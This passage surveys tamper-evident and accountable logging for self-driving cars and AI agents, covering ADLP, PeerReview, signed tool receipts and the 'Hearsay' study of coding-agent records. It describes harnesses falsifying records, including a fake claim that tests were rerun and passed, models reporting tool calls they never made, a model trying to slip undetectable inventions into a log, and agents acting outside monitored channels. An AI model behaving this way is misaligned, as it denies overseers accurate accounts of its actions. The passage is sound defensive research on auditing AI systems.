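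Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with every layer enabled, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers projected these prices from computation measured on a test network. At one event per second, a new anchor would appear every 100 seconds. Batches of ten would shorten the interval to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23.

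*NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, uses a trusted timestamp and a hash tree instead of a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one in advance, and recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on one. They did not test the alternatives against each other.

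The recorder's structured fields also made logs much easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, and one for a delegated action returned 13. Only one match in each search was relevant. Looking up the corresponding fields returned only the correct event in both cases, even in the version that had no hash chain and detected no tampering. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, and compared the recorder with a plain text log instead of a mature audit system, so the size of the improvement may differ in real investigations.

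The second design, *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026), covers exchanges between agents that may belong to different organisations. It uses Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents find each other and exchange tasks. The system records agents' published descriptions of themselves, requests and responses, changes in task status, web addresses visited and files received. It also records relationships, such as which published description led to which network address. A hash tree covers the records and relationships, and a digital signature covers the tree's root and a hash of the whole file.

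In a test of 240 exchanges, a small language model chose the agent's actions. Half of the exchanges contained a problem, such as the agent using an undeclared capability or visiting a forbidden address, and the other half were matched harmless runs. The system found the expected problem in all 120 problem runs and raised no false alarms. The checks took a median of 1.6 milliseconds, rising to about 31 milliseconds for a trace with 1,000 records and relationships.

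When Alshammari and colleagues checked only the signature and hashes, all 240 traces passed, including the 120 with problems. These checks confirmed that the files were unchanged, but finding the problems required interpreting the records and relationships. With the relationships switched off, every result was inconclusive because the rules required them. The researchers point out that software could derive the relationships again from the records, so the comparison doesn't show that the relationships need separate hashes.

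The experiment also did not measure how well the system detects tampering, since every trace was valid and the researchers left systematic tests of altered traces for later. They claim security only from the point of signing and assume that the recording software and the signer are trustworthy. The tested system has no public anchor, so a controller with the signing key could sign a changed trace, and an investigator would notice only with an independent record of the original root.

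### What early anchoring adds

Tamper-evident logs provide evidence that records have not changed since they were written, if a forger cannot recompute the protected values. Otherwise, that evidence covers only the period after an outsider receives a checkpoint. The logs provide no evidence that the records were true when written or that none are missing. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify 28 records, and the hash chain verified on all of them. Zhao and colleagues prove within a formal model that signatures, chains and checkpoints cannot establish completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no event to protect.

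Early anchoring still makes some false accounts harder to create. Haber and Stornetta observe that a company often doesn't know which of its documents will prove incriminating until long after it writes them. If it routinely timestamps all of them, it can't later alter the damaging ones without detection. In the car example, if the controller anchors its log every 100 seconds, no one can read the other driver's statement a week later and then change NONE to RIGHT without detection.

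The controller could still falsify the entry before the next anchor. Soid answered the turn-signal question in about eight seconds, so software prepared in advance could find a convenient false input within the 100 seconds. But the controller would have to build that software before the crash, and choose a false account before knowing what a traffic camera or the other car had recorded.

This protection depends on publishing the anchors on a fixed schedule and in a known place. A controller that can delay an anchor gains time to edit the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an outsider has to watch for delays. A controller could also anchor several versions of the log under different identities and later reveal the most favourable one. To rule this out, an investigator needs to know which identity the car was using before the crash. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' rules, the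 first anchor published for a batch under that identity counts, and a later conflicting one is evidence of misconduct.

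## Logs that bind two parties to one account

A controller can falsify an entry undetected before the next anchor because nobody else recorded the same event. In accountable logging, the sender and receiver of a message each obtain the other's signature on it when the entry is written, so a party that later gives a false account contradicts its own signature.

Yoon and Shao designed ADLP (Accountable Data Logging Protocol) for messages between the software components of a self-driving car. Several companies may supply those components, and after a crash each supplier has a reason to hide its part in the fault. Yoon and Shao expect a supplier to do this by making the log unusable, and they consider it unlikely that one would sabotage the driving itself.

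### Five ways to spoil a simple log

The components use a publish-subscribe system, in which one component publishes a kind of data, such as camera images, and every component that needs it subscribes. The data travels directly from the publisher to each subscriber, so no other component sees the exchange. A central relay could record every exchange, but its failure would cut off all communication between components in a moving car.

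In a simple log, the publisher and subscriber each write an entry with their own name, the type of data, the direction, the time and the data itself. Either of them can spoil the log in five ways:

- **Hiding:** it leaves out an exchange that took place.
- **Falsification:** it logs different data from what it sent or received.
- **Fabrication:** it logs an exchange that never took place.
- **Impersonation:** it writes an entry in another component's name.
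- **False timing:** it logs a wrong time, so that nobody can tell which message led to which.

Yoon and Shao illustrate the problem with a stop sign. A camera component sends an image containing the sign to a sign recogniser, which fails to recognise it, and the car drives through. To avoid liability, the recogniser logs an image without a stop sign. It could even log such images routinely, whatever it receives. An investigator cannot tell which of the two conflicting entries is true, because the entries would conflict in the same way if the camera component had sent an image without the sign and logged one with it. The recogniser could also log nothing, as if the image never arrived.

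### The exchange, message by message

Under ADLP, each component has its own private key, and the log server holds the matching public keys. Suppose the image with the stop sign is number 417:

1. The camera component hashes the number and the image together, signs the hash, and sends the image with the signature.
2. The recogniser hashes what it received, signs that hash with its own key, and returns the hash and signature as an acknowledgement.
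3. The recogniser logs the image, or only its hash to save space, with both signatures.
4. The camera component logs the image, its own signature, and the hash and signature that the recogniser returned.

If the recogniser now logs a picture of an empty road, it needs the camera component's signature on that picture, but the signature it holds matches only the image with the stop sign. It could reuse an earlier image of an empty road with its genuine signature, but that signature covers the earlier number, not 417. If it logs nothing, the camera component's entry still contains the recogniser's acknowledgement.

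The acknowledgement also protects the recogniser. Without it, the camera component could log an image it never sent, and that entry would look identical to a true one whose matching entry the recogniser had hidden.

| Failure | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Hiding | The other party's entry contains the hiding party's signature |
| Falsification | The false data does not match the signatures in the other party's entry |
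| Fabrication | The entry lacks the other party's signature for that message number |
| Impersonation | The entry lacks a valid signature from the component it names |
| False timing | The times conflict with those that neighbouring components logged |

The protection against false timing is limited. The recogniser cannot make its answer appear to have reached the planning software before the camera component sent the image, because those two components log their own times. It can still misstate a time by a smaller amount. Yoon and Shao say that the timestamps help establish the order of exchanges but do not prove exactly when each one happened.

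A recogniser might also withhold its acknowledgement of the image. In the prototype, the publisher sends a subscriber nothing new until the subscriber has acknowledged the previous message, so a recogniser that doesn't acknowledge image 417 never receives image 418. There is still no proof that it received image 417, though, and a recogniser that crashed at that moment would leave the same gap. Cutting off the images also leaves the car unable to read signs.

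Invalid signatures also make it hard to tell which component lied. Suppose the camera component sends a blurred image with random digits in place of a signature, then logs a sharp image. The recogniser truthfully logs what it received, but its entry would look the same if it had invented the image and the digits. Yoon and Shao therefore move signing out of the component's application code and into the communication software, which attaches a valid signature to every message. In their prototype, this software runs inside each component's own process, and the protocol's guarantees would not hold for a supplier that could alter it.

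### What the theorems guarantee

Yoon and Shao prove two theorems about the protocol. First, if a component logs faithfully, an auditor will find all of its entries and classify them as valid, even if other components collude. Colluding components therefore cannot make an honest one look dishonest. Second, if no components collude, the auditor can detect every unfaithful one.

The proof of the detection theorem assumes that at least one component in each exchange is faithful. Two components could violate this assumption without colluding. If the camera component and the recogniser each independently logged nothing about image 417, the log would look as if the image had never been sent.

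The theorems also assume a trusted logger that preserves whatever the components submit, because signatures in two entries don't help if someone can delete both entries.

ADLP can prove that the recogniser received an image of a stop sign and then published "no sign", which may be enough to locate the fault. It cannot show whether the recogniser's program computes "no sign" from that image or whether something else interfered.

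### The test on a miniature car

Yoon and Shao measured the overhead of ADLP on a one-tenth-scale car that drove itself around an indoor track using a camera and a laser scanner. They built the protocol into the Python version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting robot software, and did not have to change the driving components.

Hashing and signing took about 3.0 milliseconds for a 20-byte steering command and 3.5 for an image of about 920 kilobytes. Messages were delayed by roughly twice those times, because the subscriber also signed an acknowledgement before using the data. The system could still publish 60 images a second, and the car needed only 20. Average processor use was 77% without logging, 83% with the simple log and 89% with ADLP.

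For small messages, the signatures take up much more space than the data. The publisher's log entry for a steering command grew from 69 bytes to 359. The subscriber could store a hash instead of an image, which cut its entry from about 920 kilobytes to 350 bytes. ADLP's total volume was 37.3 megabytes a second, 1.1% more than that of a simple log that also stored hashes for subscribers. At that rate, a toy car with one camera would produce about 134 gigabytes an hour. Yoon and Shao say that full-size vehicles need further tests, and suggest combining the publisher's entries for different subscribers to save space.

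*Towards Explainability Robotics Performance Analysis*, a later paper on logging in robots, interprets these results as a loss of performance. The miniature car had enough spare capacity to absorb the loss, but a system already close to its processor limit might not. The experiments measured only this overhead and included no components that tried to cheat, so the evidence that cheating would be detected comes from the proofs.

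### When one company supplies every component

Yoon and Shao use the term "collusion group" for components that cover for one another, as components from the same vendor might. Members can forge their records of messages to each other or agree to log nothing. But a member cannot hide or falsify a data exchange with a component outside the group if that component logs faithfully.

If one manufacturer supplies all the driving software, every internal message may fall within one collusion group. The manufacturer could also obtain every private key and sign exchanges that never happened, including those in a simulator log. ADLP would still help an honest manufacturer find accidental errors, because a lost or garbled entry would not match its counterpart.

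Binding both parties to one log matters because that log may be the only account of what happened. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE, notes that without a human driver, the driving system "could be the only witness of a collision event".

Messages that cross the company's boundary are more useful to an investigator. In Judson and colleagues' pedestrian example, a roadside intersection manager warned the car about a cyclist. If the car and the manager had exchanged signatures, both records would contain the false word "cyclist", along with proof that the manager sent it and the car's controller received it.

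The crossroads crash involves no such exchange. The red car's turn signal reaches the blue car as light, which carries no signature. If the blue car's manufacturer controls both the camera software and the program that uses its images, it can make both record RIGHT, and ADLP will detect no mismatch.

### PeerReview: logs that other participants audit

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system that, unlike ADLP, needs no trusted logger and checks how its participants process their data. It is meant for networks of computers, called nodes, that may belong to organisations with no reason to trust each other. Each node keeps its own log, and other nodes, called its witnesses, audit it.

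The researchers explain the problem with a toy protocol in which each node has ten units of a resource, such as storage, to lend. Suppose node B lends A eight units, then lends C five more before A returns them. B has broken the rules, but A and C each see only a normal loan.

PeerReview exposes B as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Each node records its messages in a hash chain. When B sends a message, it attaches a signed statement of the log entry's number and hash, which commits B to its whole log up to that point. The receiver logs the message and returns a similar statement about its own log.
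2. **Consistency.** B might keep one log for A and another for C, each showing a single proper loan. To prevent this, A and C forward B's signed statements to B's witnesses, who ask B for the log that connects them. One chain cannot contain the hashes from both versions, so B's own signatures prove that it kept two logs.
3. **Audit.** If B puts both loans in one log, the witnesses run a reference copy of B's program on the logged inputs and compare the results. After lending eight of its ten units, the reference program would not lend five more. The log itself is then evidence against B.

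Accountable virtual machines later applied this kind of audit to all the software on a computer.

When a node does not answer a witness, the cause may be a slow network connection rather than misbehaviour, so PeerReview distinguishes between exposed and suspected nodes. A node is exposed when another node has proof of its misbehaviour that any correct node can check. A node is suspected when it has not acknowledged a message or answered a challenge. It can clear itself by responding, and correct nodes can stop dealing with it until it does.

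Haeberlen and colleagues prove two properties. *Accuracy* means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects one forever. *Completeness* means that if misbehaviour affects a correct node, some node is eventually exposed or suspected forever, although it may be an accomplice of the original offender. For example, suppose C asks B for more storage without returning what it already has, and B conceals this. Other nodes may see only B's proper replies, and they cannot expose C without B's evidence.

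The system has six assumptions:

- Each node's program is deterministic.
- Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- The hash function is secure.
- Each node has a key tied to one identity, and nobody can forge a correct node's signature.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of the program that can start from a saved state.
- For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

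If the last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss a fault, but it still does not expose a correct node. An investigator can therefore treat an exposure as strong evidence and should give less weight to a clean record, especially if the controller chose the witnesses.

A node can still report false information about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its program may process the false reading correctly, so exposing it would take other evidence, such as a satellite image or a reading from a nearby station. PeerReview also enforces only the rules in the reference program. If those rules let a participant offer no storage, the audit won't flag a participant that offers none.

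The audit also gives witnesses the reference program and lets them inspect the node's saved states, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving out parts that handle cryptographic keys or private information. A carmaker might want to withhold its decision model for commercial reasons, but witnesses then could not check the part of the program that matters most after a crash.

### What the audits cost

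Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a video-streaming system and a peer-to-peer email service. In one email experiment, the user who stored an item and the user who looked for it were never online at the same time. Three faulty nodes tried to censor the item by denying that it existed. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, and the service restored the item from its archive.

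In the file system, the simplest request took about 1.6 milliseconds, up from 0.08, and signatures accounted for most of the delay. With two witnesses per server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests, because it also had to replay the work of two others. Postponing audits until quiet periods restored nearly full speed during short bursts. In the email service, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second, and each node's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour.

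The number of witnesses limits the size of the system. If up to 10% of nodes may be faulty, each node in a network of 10,000 needs 1,000 witnesses to guarantee that every faulty node has a correct one. The traffic for comparing signed statements grows with the square of the number of witnesses per node. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email service could support only about 130 nodes on the home internet connections of the time.

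Accepting a very small risk greatly reduces the system's overhead. If a tenth of nodes are faulty, the chance that ten randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty is about 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Across 10,000 nodes, the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. If nodes also forward only a random sample of the signed statements, with a similarly small chance of missing any one offence, the researchers extrapolate that the email service could grow beyond 10,000 nodes. *TNIC* (2025) instead reduces the number of messages by using a network card that participants have to trust.

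Auditing uses a witness's time and bandwidth, so the witness has a reason to do less than its share. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) argues that PeerReview does not withstand selfish nodes and proposes a protocol that does. A court relying on such audits would need to know that the witnesses had carried them out.

### Agents that answer to different owners

Factories and warehouses may combine robots, planning software and human supervisors from several companies. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for assigning responsibility when such a group causes harm. The sender signs each message and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the recipient co-signs a delivery receipt. If someone later deletes a message, the receipts and the messages that refer to it show that it is missing.

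Audita finds a participant culpable only if its own signed conduct broke a rule registered for it and contributed to the harm. Du and Chen prove that other participants cannot make a rule-following agent culpable, even if they collude and hold valid keys. Those participants can still make the agent look involved. For example, a malicious robot could have a secret policy of issuing a dangerous command only after an innocent planner sends a message, and cite that message as its reason. The harm would then depend on the planner's message, but the planner would have broken no rule.

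In tests with forged entries, every forgery failed verification and the verdicts did not change. The verdicts depend heavily on the registered rules. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the rules, the finding of culpability flipped in about 70% of cases. Their guarantees require that nobody steals a key and that all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, which would miss an instruction given by telephone, for example.

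A language-model agent often works for one company but uses tools that belong to others, such as a bank's payment service. Those outside services could provide the missing signature. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft specification for signed records, notes that the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to call tools, has no built-in mechanism for auditing or accountability. The harness therefore usually writes the only account. Dai and colleagues found this in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, and propose an independent ledger.

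In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign a receipt for it. The receipt contains the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes of the request and result. The service encrypts these details for the agent's owner and publishes the receipt in a public tamper-evident log. A company that runs the agent on the owner's behalf cannot forge the receipt without the service's key. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log.

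An investigator should find out who holds the signing key before relying on any such receipt. Figuera's survey found several systems in which the agent's platform or a gateway the operator controls signs the receipts, so the signatures do not add an independent account. Signet, another system in the survey, does obtain a signature from the tool's server.

A service could collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt, although other services involved in the same task might hold conflicting ones. Services have little incentive to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that none had adopted his protocol. Even if the protocol were widely adopted, an agent that acted without calling a participating service would leave no receipt, so its owner could not tell whether it had done anything.

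## Whether the log leaves anything out

Missing receipts are one case of a general problem. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent and its operators write all the records, those records cannot establish that every action complied with a policy, even if nobody can alter them afterwards. A single well-documented violation can still refute the claim that every action complied.

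### Two histories with the same log

The proof assumes three things about who writes the records:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
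- If an independent writer records an approval under someone's signed-in account, that person gave the approval.

An investigator applies a rule that reads the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose an agent sent two emails, both with valid approval, and logged both. The claim "every email had approval" is true.
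2. In another possible history, the agent also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log. The claim is false, but the log is the same.
3. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
4. The only sound verdict is "undecidable".

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not reveal an email that was sent but never logged. The protected values are the same whether or not the agent sent it, so they pass every check. Independent records do not help either if a violation could happen without affecting them. For example, a mail gateway's log does not record files that the agent uploaded to a website.

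An honest team's log may be complete, and the argument does not show that omissions are likely. But to support the claim, an investigator needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. Such evidence can be a record of each action from someone other than the audited party, or the mutual signatures in ADLP when the other party logs faithfully.

Refuting the claim that every email the agent sent was approved takes less evidence than proving it. If the records establish that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of approvals contains none for it, the claim is false whatever else happened. Similarly, a thousand orderly crossings in a car's own log would not prove that the car always gives way, but one traffic-camera recording of it entering a junction without the right of way would refute that claim.

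### A month of emails

Zhao and colleagues apply the three verdicts to a hypothetical firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. The claim does not specify a period, a version of the policy or the records that would settle it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not specify which records settle a particular claim.

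They therefore rewrite the claim before looking at any records. The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires the firm's authorization server to issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the permission before the agent sends the email. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient, so the person can approve a batch at once.

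The investigator has three logs, one written by the agent, one by the authorization server, and one by the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

| Email | Agent log | Authorization log | Gateway log | Verdict on this email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Sent under a named permission | A person approved the same recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | Delivered at 10:02:15 with a matching hash | Complies |
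| tx-23 | Sent to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window; no permission named | Complete, with no matching approval | Delivered with a matching hash | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | Sent; no permission named | Missing for that hour | Not specified | Undecidable |
| Unnumbered email | No entry | No matching approval | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The March claim as a whole is contradicted because of tx-23. The agent's own interface recorded the confirmation in the chat window, which does not count as approval under P-7. The finding shows that the email went out without the required permission, not that the user wanted to stop it.

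The records don't show who or what sent the unnumbered email, because the gateway identifies the account and not the sender. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The agent log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct. A gateway record of which program sent each email could settle the question.

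Without tx-23, an investigator still couldn't tell whether the March claim was true. To support it, the investigator would need a complete gateway log for March and a matching approval for every delivery.

The verdict on tx-23 also requires a complete authorization log for the whole period when someone could have approved the email. If the missing hour came before tx-23, it might have included the approval, and whether tx-23 was a violation would be undecidable too.

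### When the assumptions fail

In this example, "independent" means independent of the agent's team. The firm's identity team exports the authorization log and its IT department exports the gateway log. This may be enough for an internal auditor, but not for a court investigating the firm, because the firm controls all three logs and could remove the same email from each.

A log written by an independent system can also contain errors. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a way to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant use a file's contents without its name appearing in the audit event. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 and reportedly chose not to notify customers. The customers did not control the audit system, but an investigator relying on it could still have missed files that a user had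 reached.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish action coverage from record fidelity. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity measures whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, the action is covered but can't be reconstructed.

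The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also doubtful. Dai and colleagues made a harness add false sentences to its record, and a language model can report a tool call it never made. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that carries out the model's tool calls (the runtime) signs a receipt for each call with a key the model does not have. If the model refers to a receipt that does not exist, the invention is easy to detect. But the controller normally operates the runtime and could sign false receipts itself.

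Invented entries do not weaken the impossibility result, because they only add histories that fit the same log, but they can weaken a refutation. For tx-23, the gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry were invented, a person might have sent the email.

### What deployed agents record

Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on real agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues measured how often agents' records go wrong and who can tell. They ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on fourteen software-repair tasks, for up to seven minutes per run. The language models were Claude Sonnet 5 in 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

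The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log for auditing, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no such log.

This audit relied on a language model that had to cite files and line numbers. A model from another company also found no such record. Human reviewers did not check the finding about outside records, but they checked a sample of other properties and agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 judgments, just below the 80% target set in advance.

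A hash chain built into the framework would not fill this gap, since aider's hash chain passed verification on all 28 falsified records. Fourteen of those records had an added sentence claiming that the model had rerun the tests and that all had passed.

SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records even when nobody interfered with it. It accepts one tool call at a time, so when a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It then leaves both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 SWE-agent runs, and 37 were missing from the records of 19 runs. Of the 37 missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

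SWE-agent did not run the calls it rejected, so leaving them out of the log does not hide any action on the computer. But the model received each rejection before choosing its next step, so an investigator trying to explain that step would be missing one of the model's inputs. Across 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

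### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could detect a change in a record without any outside evidence. They copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. Three language models and a panel of people judged the originals and copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
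| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, partly because it flagged so many records, including many unaltered ones. If one record in ten had been altered, fewer than a fifth of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about half of Claude's.

These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers revised their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek's model did significantly better than guessing, at 60.9%.

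Omissions written into the record from the start were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek doubted 11 of 14 honest records but only 8 of 14 with a missing reply. Both did better with the invented sentence, which described a test run although the record contained no output from one. Claude flagged it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

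The models were much better at diagnosing software faults. They identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs from the record, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But they overestimated how many of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude classified 87% of its citations this way, while a mechanical check put the share at 69%. The gap was larger for DeepSeek (94% against 48%) and Gemini (96% against 41%). An investigator could therefore get a correct diagnosis along with a misleading account of how well the evidence supports it.

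### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues address this by having a party outside the audited system's control keep its own record of the same events. A harness has to contact the model to get decisions and act on the computer to carry them out, so they record events at both points. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. Other software on the computer logs each process that starts and each file that changes.

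Both streams go into a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot edit, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest row. Another program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes any later edits.

To compare the accounts, software divides them into items such as a passage of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. It then checks for matches in both directions:

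- **From ledger to record.** If an item is in the ledger but not in the harness's record, the harness left it out. This check first revealed SWE-agent's missing tool calls.
- **From record to ledger.** If an item is in the harness's record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it. This check found aider's false claim about the tests.

Some mismatches occur even when the log is correct. A run may end before the harness sends the last tool output back to the model, so that output appears in the record but not in the model traffic. The researchers therefore have to exempt such text from the software's check, and the number of false alarms depends on how well they choose the exemptions.

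The two checks found all 28 of aider's falsified records. The next tests used altered records that the software read one at a time, without the originals:

| Records | Inventions found | Changes found | Omissions found | All alterations found | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 after adding exemptions; 37 before |
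| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last column shows the number of flags from the record-to-ledger check. On the DeepSeek runs, the exemptions named in advance left 37 honest records flagged, mostly because of final tool outputs. The researchers then read these records and added exemptions, which reduced the number to one. Because they fitted the added exemptions to these records, the lower number is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new ones.

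The researchers finalized all the rules before starting the GPT-5.5 runs, and the check raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The ledger-to-record check flagged 15 of them, but all 15 were SWE-agent records that really were missing calls. The rules also flagged all 199 records that the researchers compared with a ledger from a different task, so they were not simply too lenient.

The result for the two harnesses added later is slightly less straightforward because the scoring needed a correction. The scoring program, which was finalized in advance, misread opencode's database export and counted only 3 of 8 omissions. The total of 52 includes all 8, which the researchers found after decoding the export correctly.

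In the last test, a language model received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and tried to add an invention to each of 100 records without being detected. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether that sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version limited how often a record could reuse the same ledger entry. It caught all 50 inventions in the second half of the test but flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records from the DeepSeek runs.

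### When the model receives the same lie

Comparing messages does not detect false information if the harness sends the model the same false information it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues tested this in the experiment where added code changed failing test results to passing ones. The false result entered the ledger with the rest of the model's messages, so the ledger and the harness's record matched.

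When a program ends, it returns an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The process ledger contained a failure code for the test program, while the harness reported a pass. Comparing the two revealed the false pass in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change and raised no false alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

The model repaired the software anyway in 12 of the 14 runs with the added code. In the other two, Claude correctly concluded from the harness's record that the fault remained. When it also received the ledger, it changed its answer and reported that both faults were fixed. The ledger was an accurate copy of what the harness had sent the model, but Claude treated it as evidence that the tests had passed.

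Commands can also change by accident between the model and the computer. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in 261 work sessions on Windows. For example, a command containing `console.log("test")` can lose its quotation marks and arrive as `console.log(test)`, which has a different meaning.

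Yang and colleagues replaced the receiving program with one that only reported what it received, so they could see what arrived without running old commands again. Claude Code's command tool had changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In 80.7% of the cases where it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error.

An accurate copy of the model's message would not reveal this kind of change. Dai and colleagues' ledger includes the processes that started, but their two message checks do not compare those entries with the harness's record. An investigator who needs to know which command ran would have to make that comparison separately.

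### Who controls the second writer

Dai and colleagues assume that the ledger's operator is honest. The operator could rewrite the ledger, and an operator who also runs the harness could make the harness's account match it.

The company that supplies the model may hold its own records of the model calls. The researchers retrieved the supplier's records of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Each was identical to the ledger's copy, and the checks gave the same results with either. For the two harnesses added later, the supplier returned records of only 426 of the 584 calls, and all 426 matched. A supplier's records cannot confirm which processes ran, and a controller that runs a model on its own machines has no outside supplier to provide them.

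Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, accept that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder when one party controls all the records. An investigator can only look for contradictions with records that other parties hold. Their proposed architecture numbers the entries on each channel it monitors, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If entry 42 disappears, the jump from 41 to 43 shows that it is missing. Numbering would not reveal an event that the recorder never numbered.

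Sardianos and colleagues also want the organisation deploying an agent to publish a signed list of the channels it will monitor and those it knows it will not monitor. A court could then tell whether evidence had gone missing or had never existed. This would make it harder for a controller that lost a log to claim it had never kept one.

An agent might also act through an unmonitored channel. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. When they repeated the aider test under the same confinement, the harness could not download information about its model and seven runs stopped after one call, which showed that the confinement worked.

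An agent that sends emails, makes payments and uses many websites is harder to confine. Its controller could route each kind of action through a gateway, but even a complete record from those gateways would cover only the actions that pass through them. Figuera suggests collecting regular "heartbeat" receipts from a chosen group of outside services, which could make an unexpected gap easier to notice. His current protocol does not include them.

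Records can also be left out when someone searches a complete log. The operator of a public log might return ten matching receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten returned would still pass the cryptographic checks. Figuera proposes three remedies. The operator could sign a statement that the results are exhaustive, the investigator could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several logs.

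### Storage and privacy

For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the information the ledger had to store took up 1.08 times as much space as the harnesses' records. The tested version of the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as those records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

Privacy is a harder problem because a ledger of model traffic copies every prompt and reply, including any personal or confidential information. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can access them and how long they are stored. For the email policy, the gateway would need to record the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sender's identity, but not the text of the message.

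Figuera's encrypted receipts keep their contents private, but outsiders can still see which service signed each one and which ones belong to the same authorization. If the owner loses the decryption key, the receipts become unreadable. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping hashes longer than the data they protect.

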